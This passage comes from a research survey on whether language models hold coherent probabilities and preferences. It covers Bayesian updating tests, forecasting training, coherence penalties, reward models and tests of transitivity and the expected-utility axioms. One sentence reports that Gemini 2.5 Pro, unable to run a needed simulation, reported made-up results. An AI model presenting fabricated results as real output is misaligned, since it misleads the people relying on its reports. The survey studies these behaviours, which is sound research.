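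Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly on both tasks. In a ProteinWorld example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement should have raised the probability of the first protein from 25% to 96.7% and reduced another's to 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It favored the right protein but gave the other about ten times the correct probability. With reasoning, it calculated the exact answer. In Twenty Questions, its judgments stayed mostly consistent with reasoning for up to ten questions.

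A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula for the answer. Filbry and colleagues show what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in one case after two measurements:

| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
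| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

In the reasoning-only attempt, Gemini described the simulation it needed but could not run, and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it used rough approximations that gave zero probability to two possibilities that had not been ruled out. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence can raise a probability from zero. With access to Python, Gemini wrote and ran a correct simulation.

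These results show that models can carry out Bayes' rule as a calculation. The prompt contained the whole history of measurements, so a model could compute each posterior from the beginning without carrying over earlier errors. Similarly, in Potash's tests of factual judgments, gaps nearly vanished on simple items when the prompt supplied every number. Neither result shows that a model revises its probabilities correctly when nobody has laid out the calculation.

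### Updating over a long interaction

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tracked models' probabilities through repeated games. In the simplest game, the model and its opponent each choose A or B in every round. The prompt describes two possible types of opponent, which play A with different frequencies, and the model has to infer which type it faces. This is the two-coin problem with the opponent's moves as the flips. The other games were a form of poker, where the unknown was another player's card, and The Chameleon, a word game where one player hides their identity.

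The researchers obtained two sets of probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They got the first by asking each model for its opinion, and the second by training a probe, a simple linear formula, to predict the hidden fact from the network's activity just before the model chose its move. They then calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for both sets as the games went on.

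Early in the games, the internal probabilities followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones, but both followed it less closely as play continued. The coefficient for internal probabilities fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the simplest game and by the third turn of the other two. In Llama, the slope began near 1 and then declined, so the network updated by about the right amount after early moves and too little after later ones.

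Bayes' rule gives the first, fifth and fifteenth moves equal weight when the opponent's strategy is fixed. By round 15, probes could extract the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's network most easily, and the middle moves least easily. This uneven memory could cause poor updating, though a move that is easy to extract doesn't necessarily have much influence. The probes may also cause some of the decline, since they are separate formulas that the researchers fitted to the correct answers.

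The prompt in these games asked only for a move, so the internal probabilities precede any written reasoning. That makes them more comparable to Filbry and colleagues' results without reasoning, which were also poor.

Other training can improve this kind of updating. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended flights to a user and learned the user's tastes from five rounds of choices. A version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, which were sometimes wrong, agreed with that Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a version trained on the user's actual choices. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version.

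## Training models to be coherent

The pretraining loss never compares a model's answers across separate prompts, but later training can. Some researchers reward a model for accurate forecasts and check whether it also becomes more coherent. Others correct the forecasts after the model makes them, or penalize contradictions during training.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A perfectly accurate forecaster would also be coherent, so training on outcomes might remove contradictions without anyone looking for them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to write about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning and called the result OpenForecaster. For each question, the model gives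 one answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is

1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right
−q² if it is wrong

The first 1 rewards accuracy, and the rest is a form of the Brier score. If the answer's real chance of being right is r, the expected reward is r + 2rq − q², which is highest when the model reports an honest probability, q = r.

Without the extra point for accuracy, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01. A model trained without that point answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the point raises the expected reward for the guess to 0.11. With it, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

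Chandak and colleagues then ran the ten consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028, which Paleka and colleagues had released. These are some of the average log-market arbitrage scores:

| Check | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "A and B" | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% |
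| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Three-event conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten combined | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives an overall improvement of 44%, but the detailed scores imply 15%. The statistical score, which allows for some random error, improved by only 4%.

Before training, the average negation score was about the same as the score for answering 60% to both Boston questions. Afterwards, it was equivalent to the score for answering 62% to both. The reward may not have reflected this problem because it scores one question at a time, and each open-ended question came from a different article. Only about 2,000 of the 54,000 training questions had yes-or-no answers, while all the consistency checks use yes-or-no questions. In a separate comparison, training on open-ended questions alone did not improve forecasts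 on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

Training did improve the model's calibration, even on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. A proper score can therefore make a model more accurate and better calibrated while worsening one of its simplest contradictions. These results come from one small model, so the increase on negations might not appear in others.

### Repairing finished forecasts

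Paleka and colleagues corrected a forecasting model's answers without changing the model. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates questions related to the original one, collects the model's forecasts on all of them, and uses arbitrage between the forecasts to adjust them until they are consistent. This improved consistency on the checks the procedure used, but not on other checks, and did not make the forecasts more accurate.

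Correcting one kind of inconsistency could leave another in place. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, so the correction changes the first forecast to 50%. When the question is reworded, the model gives 70% to the event and 50% to its opposite, so the correction changes the 70% to 60%. Each corrected forecast and its opposite add up to 100%, but the corrected forecasts for the event still differ between the two wordings.

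The lack of gain in accuracy is also compatible with the domination theorem, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score over all the related events. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the real probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse. The expected total penalty still falls by 0.015, because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

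Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a supervisor, to decide which of the conflicting forecasts to trust. For each question in their ForecastBench test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite event, about rival outcomes that covered every possibility, and about higher or lower thresholds. The supervisor, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, read all of GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group together with the reasoning behind them, and produced new probabilities. Its training loss was

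0.33 × accuracy + 0.34 × distance + 0.33 × inconsistency

Here, accuracy is the Brier score on the original questions, and distance is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The inconsistency term penalizes probabilities that should add up to 100% but don't, and thresholds whose probabilities are in the wrong order.

The supervisor reduced the Brier score on new questions from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. It also reduced the three kinds of contradiction by 82% to 90%. Yuan and colleagues compared it with simpler methods and with versions that lacked one of its parts:

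| Method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Thresholds out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervisor | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No inconsistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts, no supervisor | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
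| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Moving to the nearest coherent forecast removed every contradiction of the tested kinds, but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The score covers only the original questions, while the average group contained about seven questions. Domination applies only to the group's total score, so accuracy on the original questions could have stayed the same or fallen. The last row of the table doesn't contradict the theorem either, because GPT-5.1 produced the new probabilities itself, and they did not have to dominate the old ones.

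The reasoning seems to account for most of the supervisor's gain in accuracy, since without it the supervisor did about as well as the plain correction. Neither removing the inconsistency term nor replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of one question reduced the gain, so most of it didn't depend on making the forecasts agree. Training for accuracy may still make forecasts more consistent. In the table, training for accuracy alone roughly halved the errors in sums when the supervisor could see the related forecasts together.

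The supervisor helped more on the opposite questions, where the Brier score fell by 20%, even though the accuracy term didn't include them. The inconsistency term may have carried information from the original questions to their opposites. GPT-5.1's forecasts on the opposites were also worse to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

A correction can even improve the total Brier score while reducing the number of right answers. Suppose a model assigns a true statement a probability of 60% in one wording and 20% in another. Changing both to 40% lowers the total penalty from 0.80 to 0.72, but moves the 60% answer to the wrong side of 50%. When Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's answers in this way, the share of answers on the right side of 50% rose from 53% to 61% for statements and their negations, but fell from 50% to 47% for pairs of paraphrases.

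### Penalizing contradictions during training

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training should score groups of related answers as well as single ones. In their simplest version, training maximizes

ordinary objective + λ × average of φ

where φ is 0 if a model's answers to related prompts are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They also describe two stricter versions, one that allows only consistent models and one that pulls the model toward the nearest consistent distribution of answers.

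Pres and colleagues accept that scoring answers one at a time could in principle produce a consistent model, but this would require a regular enough world, a flexible enough network and text that covers enough of the possible questions. They doubt that more text will achieve this, because developers have already used most of the easily obtained text and contradictions persist. They argue for a research program and report no new experiments.

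If φ compares sampled answers rather than probabilities, rewarding agreement encourages extreme confidence. Suppose a model answers "yes" to whether it will rain with probability p, and "yes" to whether it will stay dry with probability 1 − p. These probabilities are coherent, but two sampled answers will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50%, 18% when p is 90%, and zero only when p is 0% or 100%. For calibration, Pres and colleagues instead use a proper scoring rule to compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right.

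Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit itself as the penalty, calculated over a whole list of related events. This penalty requires no data on which events happened.

The bettor's stakes also show how to change the answers. When there is a single best set of bets, a small change in a probability changes the profit by that amount times minus the stake on the event. Against 60/60, the bettor's stakes are −½ and −½, so lowering either probability by one point reduces the profit by half a point. Training that lowered both equally would stop at 50/50, even if it rained on only 30% of days. Andrews therefore recommends adding the penalty to other training objectives, but does not test it in training.

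A penalty of this kind would compete with text prediction if developers added it to the pretraining loss. In the two-author example, the log loss is lowest when the model answers 70% to formal prompts and 30% to casual ones. Write the answers as 50% + d and 50% − d, so that the arbitrage profit is d. The model then minimizes

−0.7 log(0.5 + d) − 0.3 log(0.5 − d) + λd

With λ = 0.3, the best answers are about 63% and 37%. The contradiction disappears only when λ reaches 0.8, and the model then predicts the authors' text worse. The conflict would disappear if training scored the answers against the truth instead of the authors' opinions.

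LawZero, a nonprofit founded by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, plans to build coherence into its main training objective. Potash describes its proposed Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Its Predictor component learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to statements, including possible explanations of the evidence. The Predictor can answer a question directly or average its answers over explanations from a second component. The objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities among these explanations, so the two methods should agree in a well-trained Predictor.

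According to Potash, LawZero's objective has a single minimum, at the correct Bayesian probabilities. A penalty on contradictions alone has many minima, since any coherent set of answers reduces it to zero. Training with LawZero's objective may still not reach the correct probabilities. In Potash's tests of seven models without this training, averaging over explanations gave a more accurate answer than asking directly in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so it can't simply replace asking directly.

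### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy has tested a coherence penalty in training. The first experiment used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and updated only a small set of added weights over 1,000 steps. A control version learned to answer yes-or-no questions about real-world facts, using the log loss. Another version received the same questions plus a penalty equal to the best guaranteed profit from two kinds of bets:

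- |P(A) + P(not A) − 1| / 2, for a statement and its negation in one question format
- |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| / 2, for one statement in the Russian and English question formats

With bets this simple, the program can calculate the bettor's best move exactly at each step. Across four runs from different random starting points, the bettor's median profit on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the control and 0.237 before training. However, two of the four runs achieved this with consistent answers that didn't track the truth. They did no better than chance on questions that required chaining two comparisons, such as working out who is tallest. Dragonevskiy found that when training failed this way, the model either gave about 50% to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but had little connection to the facts.

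Neither pattern gives the bettor any profit. The factual questions gave the model some incentive to be accurate, but nothing scored the accuracy of the statements used in the bets.

The second experiment added that score. The loss became

log loss on facts + 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × (p − t)²

where t is 1 if a statement in a bet is true and 0 if it is false. For the negation of a statement, the target is 1 − t. Statements about fictional things have no target because the honest answer is close to 50%.

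| Training | Negation, median profit | Between formats, average profit | Transitivity, average profit | Factual accuracy | Accuracy on chained comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.0036 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.0200 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts and bettor | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.0060 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, bettor and Brier score | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

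The third row comes from the first experiment and the others from the second, which had ten runs for each trained version. With the Brier score added, the model kept the coherence and recovered the accuracy, although one of the ten runs still clearly deteriorated. The weight on the bettor's profit was also lower than in the first experiment, but four further runs at the original weight averaged 95% on the chained comparisons. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also began checking each run every 200 steps and keeping the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence. This may explain part of the improvement, because it would discard some collapsed versions.

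#### Separating the bettor from the Brier score

Another test removed the bettor and kept the Brier score. The average profit between formats was 0.137, no better than with facts alone, so the whole improvement between formats came from the bettor. On negations, the Brier score alone reduced the median profit from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the bettor reduced it to 0.0015. The Brier score should help with negations because it pushes a statement and its negation toward targets that add up to 1.

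Dragonevskiy also replaced the exact bettor with a small network that had to learn to find good bets. It chose among four genuine bets and four decoys, which paired a statement with the negation of an unrelated one. The network's only inputs were the prices and superficial features such as shared words. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, up from about 50%, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as with the exact bettor. Accuracy on chained comparisons was lower, at 74%. The overall result is encouraging for ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations in advance, but the program still used known relations to calculate each bet's profit.

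#### Transfer to other contradictions

The bets in training involved two statements at a time, while transitivity tests involve three. Dragonevskiy had predicted that training on one level would help with new examples at that level but not at the next level up. But in all ten runs, the profit on transitivity tests ended up lower than with facts alone, and on average it was also lower than before training. The untrained model had almost no incoherence of this kind, so most of the benefit came from preventing the increase that training on facts alone had caused. In the first experiment, conjunctions, which also involve three statements, stayed at the untrained model's level.

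Dragonevskiy repeated the main experiment with Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters from a different family. The median profit on negations fell almost to zero, but the average fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. This means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation still missed adding up to 100% by about 15 percentage points on average. Most pairs were almost perfectly coherent, but a minority contained large contradictions. The negation results for the smaller Qwen model are medians, so that model could have similar contradictions that the results don't show.

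The Phi-3.5 runs also included a test with a new wording for negation. The training statements used a Russian phrase meaning "it is not the case that", and the test statements used one meaning "it is false that". The median profit with the new phrase was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. This was still much higher than the profit with the trained phrase, which was almost exactly zero. The model had therefore learned something more general than one phrase, though all the test statements followed the same templates as the training statements.

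#### A larger model

Training was less stable for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In four runs with the same settings, the profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats from 0.059 to 0.030. But one run's factual accuracy collapsed to 51%, and another run narrowly missed the standard for a stable result.

Dragonevskiy then halved the weight on the bettor's profit in two runs and, in two others, raised the weight on the Brier score from 0.5 to 0.8. All four runs stayed accurate, scoring 76% to 80% on facts and at least 98% on chained comparisons. This suggests the original weights were wrong for a larger model, but two runs per setting are too few to be confident.

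### How much coherence pretraining supplies

All the models in these training experiments had already gone through post-training, so the remaining contradictions can't be attributed to pretraining alone. A lack of capacity probably didn't cause the small Qwen model's negation errors, because training a small set of added weights for 1,000 steps removed most of the errors. The model's earlier training had done too little to make those answers consistent.

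Training a model for accuracy makes it somewhat more coherent, though unevenly. It cut OpenForecaster's arbitrage score by 15% overall but made its forecasts on negations less coherent. Training only on facts raised the small Qwen model's accuracy by 28 percentage points but made its answers to transitivity tests less coherent. The supervisor without an inconsistency term did better, probably because it received the related forecasts together. Pretraining is more like the first two cases when related questions appear in separate documents, and its targets are what people wrote, which is sometimes false. Pretraining should therefore produce partial coherence, mostly as a by-product of accuracy.

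Pretraining may bring larger models closer to coherence than smaller ones. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly coherent, apparently without any training for that purpose. But each prompt contained the relevant evidence, and GPT-6.1 Sol had also gone through post-training. To measure the contribution of pretraining, researchers could run the same bets against a base model at several points during pretraining, and again after each stage of post-training.

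## Whether the pressure reaches preferences

Language models state preferences as well as probabilities. A user might ask whether Boston or Seattle is better for a weekend trip, and a model acting for someone may have to choose between two investments. The argument from proper scoring rules doesn't cover these answers. Tomorrow's weather determines the penalty for a 60% forecast of rain, but no event shows whether Boston is the better trip. Without an outcome, a preference can't be scored, so there is no theorem that contradictory preferences score worse than consistent ones.

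In pretraining, a stated preference is text to predict like any other. Suppose three people write equally often about weekend trips. The first ranks the cities Boston, Seattle, Chicago from best to worst, the second ranks them Seattle, Chicago, Boston, and the third ranks them Chicago, Boston, Seattle. Two of the three prefer Boston to Seattle, two prefer Seattle to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Boston. A model that predicts their text perfectly gives each of these preferences a probability of 2/3. The preferences it is most likely to state therefore form a cycle, even though each writer is consistent.

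The model's average loss on these answers is 0.637 nats. To break the circle, it would have to lower one of the three probabilities to 50% or less, which would raise the loss on that question to at least 0.693 nats. The loss similarly favored contradictory answers about rainfall from the two-author model, but rainfall records could have corrected those, whereas no record shows which city is better for a weekend.

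The three probabilities are also coherent, like those of the three authors who ranked players by height. A model can therefore assign coherent probabilities to what people say and still express circular preferences.

### Cycles and money pumps

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, which resembles a Dutch book. Suppose a traveler has the circular preferences above, holds a ticket to Boston, and will pay a dollar to swap any ticket for one they prefer. A trader gives them Chicago for Boston, then Seattle for Chicago, then Boston for Seattle. The traveler ends up with the original ticket and three dollars less.

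As with a Dutch book, the traveler can refuse to trade. The pump also harms only an agent that bears the cost of its trades. A base model owns nothing, and the pretraining loss doesn't record trades, so a cycle doesn't harm it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that if a model trades for someone else, that person loses the money. Training would discourage cycles only if developers rewarded the model for its trading results and other traders exploited its cycles during training.

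If a set of bets based on a model's probabilities would guarantee it a loss, then some other probabilities would have lower log loss whatever happens, provided that training scores those forecasts together. A money pump against the model's preferences doesn't correspond to any such guaranteed reduction in the pretraining loss.

### The expected-utility axioms

Transitivity is one of four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to describe rational choice under risk. The axioms apply to lotteries, which are lists of possible results with a probability for each. For any lotteries L, M and N:

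- Completeness: the agent prefers L to M, prefers M to L, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same chance of N doesn't change which of them is better.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when some utility function u gives every result a number and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

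U(L) = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of result xᵢ. The axioms place no limits on which results the agent values. As Andrews stresses, a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible goals.

### What a reward model ranks

Post-training brings human preferences into the loss directly. When reinforcement learning relies on human ratings, the model that predicts the ratings is called a reward model. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

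P(people choose a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Training minimizes the log loss on the comparisons. Log loss is a proper score, but here it scores predictions of which answer a rater chose, not of which answer is better.

A reward model always ranks the answers to a prompt transitively because it gives each answer a number, and if r(a) is above r(b) and r(b) is above r(c), then r(a) is above r(c). The absence of cycles comes from the formula rather than the log loss. If raters' choices followed the same two-to-one cycle as the weekend trips, the reward model would minimize its loss by scoring all three answers equally, for a loss of 0.693. A more flexible model that reproduced the cycle would have a lower loss.

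Developers then train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce answers with high scores. The policy can still state circular preferences, because the reward model scores answers, not the things they describe. Suppose it scores "Boston" higher when the prompt offers Boston or Seattle, "Seattle" higher when the prompt offers Seattle or Chicago, and "Chicago" higher when the prompt offers Chicago or Boston. There are six scores, two for each prompt, and nothing in training compares them across prompts. A policy that earned the highest reward on every prompt would give these three answers, which together form a circular preference.

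A cycle from pretraining can also survive. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the standard version, with a penalty weight of β, the best policy satisfies

log-odds after training = log-odds before + [r(a) − r(b)] / β

If the raters never considered weekend trips and the reward model scores both answers equally, the policy keeps its original two-to-one odds for every pair.

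Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Utility Engineering* against treating a reward model as a description of the trained model's own values. Post-training could still make preferences more consistent, so researchers have to measure what models choose.

### Cycles in forced choices

Most of the evidence comes from forced choices between two options. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or a devastating asteroid impact. They asked 23 chat models which of two events they preferred and let them answer only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders, usually ten times each.

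To measure transitivity, the researchers drew random sets of three events and calculated the probability of a cycle. A model that chose by flipping coins would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The probability fell steeply as models grew, to less than 1% in the largest.

They also tested whether a utility function could describe all of a model's choices. They gave each event a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ², and predicted

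P(x preferred to y) = Φ[ (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately in larger models. A simple linear formula could also recover the utilities from the activity inside the larger networks. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

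Some of these comparisons are easy because almost any sensible ranking puts $500,000 above $10 and $10 above an asteroid impact. Options that differ this much rarely produce cycles, so a low rate of cycles among them doesn't show that a model has a settled order for options that are nearly equal.

Nor did a consistent utility function guarantee acceptable values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

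The models described above also never faced the consequences of their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two Quora-style questions, named the one it preferred to answer, and then answered it. The 200 questions fell into ten categories, including relationship advice and troubleshooting, and each model compared 900 pairs. More capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

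This is better evidence than hypothetical choices alone, because a preference for one kind of task affects what the model does. It still isn't a money pump, because the models weren't charged when their choices formed a cycle.

### How the order of the options affects the results

Many models favor whichever option appears in a particular position. The most extreme case in the study by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues was Llama 3.3 70B, which favored the first of two work tasks by odds of 257 to 1 after the researchers accounted for the tasks themselves. The effect of this bias on a transitivity test depends on how the researchers arrange the options:

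| Arrangement | Result for a model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|
| Random order for each pair | Cycles in about 25% of sets of three |
| Both orders, averaged | Apparent indifference between all options |
| The same sequence in every pair | A perfectly transitive ranking |

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues presented the options in random order and counted the choices as the models made them, so position bias could create cycles. When they excluded the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models, and the rank correlation was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. For a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, also not significant.

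The researchers prefer the figures for all 20 models, because circular choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from confused values. That reasoning seems right if the concern is whether someone could exploit the model. The figures are less convincing as evidence that more capable models have a more settled ranking of tasks. Models that reason before answering also had less position bias on average, which may account for part of the trend.

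Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options instead. They argue that a model picks by position when it is indifferent but has to choose a letter. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging also improved the fitted utilities' predictions of new choices. These results support their interpretation for close decisions, but averaging can still hide choices that would look inconsistent to a user, who sees only one order.

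*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much averaging can hide. The researchers asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer from the first token.

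| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with every choice at least 50% likely to follow it | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with every choice at least 90% likely to follow it | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of several transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

Thirty-six is far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each pair, its preferences would be transitive only about 0.24% of the time (7! of the 2²¹ possible patterns). But reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second-least serious. If the researchers listed the principles in the same sequence throughout a set, position bias could have helped some sets pass.

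When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of choices, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking. The four rankings were almost identical, all with physical harm first and disloyalty last. But the averaged rankings didn't match the choices in any individual set.

The third row of the table bears on the effects of pretraining. A model that predicted many people, each with a consistent ranking, would have probabilities that fit a mixture of those rankings. For any three options, these must satisfy

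P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The weekend example passes the mixture test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, even though no single ranking fits it. Most of the moral choices failed the test, so the models weren't simply averaging consistent people. Position bias and post-training may both have shifted the probabilities, and some of the people who wrote the training text were inconsistent.

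### Choices between gambles

Models are more likely to choose transitively when the options come with numbers. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose, without reasoning, between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation. They corrected for position by comparing each pair in both orders. When a model's first two choices implied a third, the third agreed in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. A simple formula that rewards expected return and penalizes risk described most of the models' choices well.

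The strength of the preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two shouldn't affect the choice between them, but it typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. This rarely reversed a clear preference, and it mattered most when the two portfolios were close.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four expected-utility axioms. To test completeness, they offered choices such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow in both orders and checked whether the answer stayed the same. To test transitivity, they asked for comparisons within sets of three options, some about money and some about moral questions.

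The continuity test was a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. The value of p rose from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, and a consistent model should switch to the gamble only once. The independence test checked whether a preference for $30 over $20 held when each prize had a 67% chance and both options otherwise paid $10.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, across several model families. But in the continuity and independence tests, the researchers told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model could pass these tests by following the instruction and calculating an expected value, without having any preferences of its own.

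Other tests by Tak and colleagues did not specify a goal, and the reasoning models still tended to maximize expected money. When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a stated chance of winning, it switched from one to the other almost exactly where their expected values were equal. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely changed with expected value.

The written reasoning doesn't always explain the choice. When the researchers offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, its reasoning concluded that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but it answered $30.

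A model also needs consistent beliefs to choose well between gambles. Tak and colleagues offered models $30 for drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the second held 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most models strongly preferred the first urn. That choice is reasonable for someone who thinks the second urn is probably mostly black. But if the same model preferred the first urn when the prize was for drawing black, no single probability could explain both choices, because the chances of red and black in the second urn must add to 100%.

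Mazeika and colleagues tested a similar link between beliefs and preferences. They compared a model's utility for an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, with the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. The two were closer in more capable models, even though the prompts stated no probabilities.

### Choices from budgets

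Economists test preferences in much the same way as de Finetti tested probabilities, using a person's choices from budgets and no information about what the person ought to want. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other was affordable. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of these preferences in which the person bought the last bundle when the first was strictly cheaper.

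In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved what is now called Afriat's theorem: a finite list of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains all of them. The function can always be chosen so that it increases with the amount of every good.

Suppose a shopper has $12 a week to spend on apples and oranges:

| | Apple price | Orange price | Purchase | Cost of the other week's purchase |
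|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 oranges | $9 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 oranges | $9 |

Each week, the shopper could have bought the other week's fruit and saved $3, so the choices violate GARP. If these prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle when it cost $9 and sell it to the shopper for $12 when the shopper wanted it.

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. To compute it, we multiply every budget by the same factor when deciding what was affordable. The index is the largest factor at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, shrinking the budgets to just under 75% makes the $9 bundles unaffordable, so the index is 0.75. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

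Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, ran this test on four models. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In the risk version, each account had a 50% chance of paying out. In the social version, one account belonged to another person. The researchers repeated the whole exercise 100 times per model.

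| | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, averages in earlier experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

These scores are high, but simple rules can also achieve them. A model that always put all its points in the account with the better exchange rate would score 1, because that maximizes the total payoff. So would a model that ignored the exchange rates and split its points evenly, because that maximizes the product of the two payoffs. The even split resembles a forecast of 50% on every question. Simulated random choosers do badly, however, and all four models scored significantly higher than they did.

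The models could also see their earlier choices, so they had a chance to stay consistent within one conversation. When the researchers put all 25 rounds in a single prompt, or replaced free allocation with a list of 21 options, the two small models scored lower but the two large ones didn't. Neither version tested whether a model would choose consistently across separate conversations.

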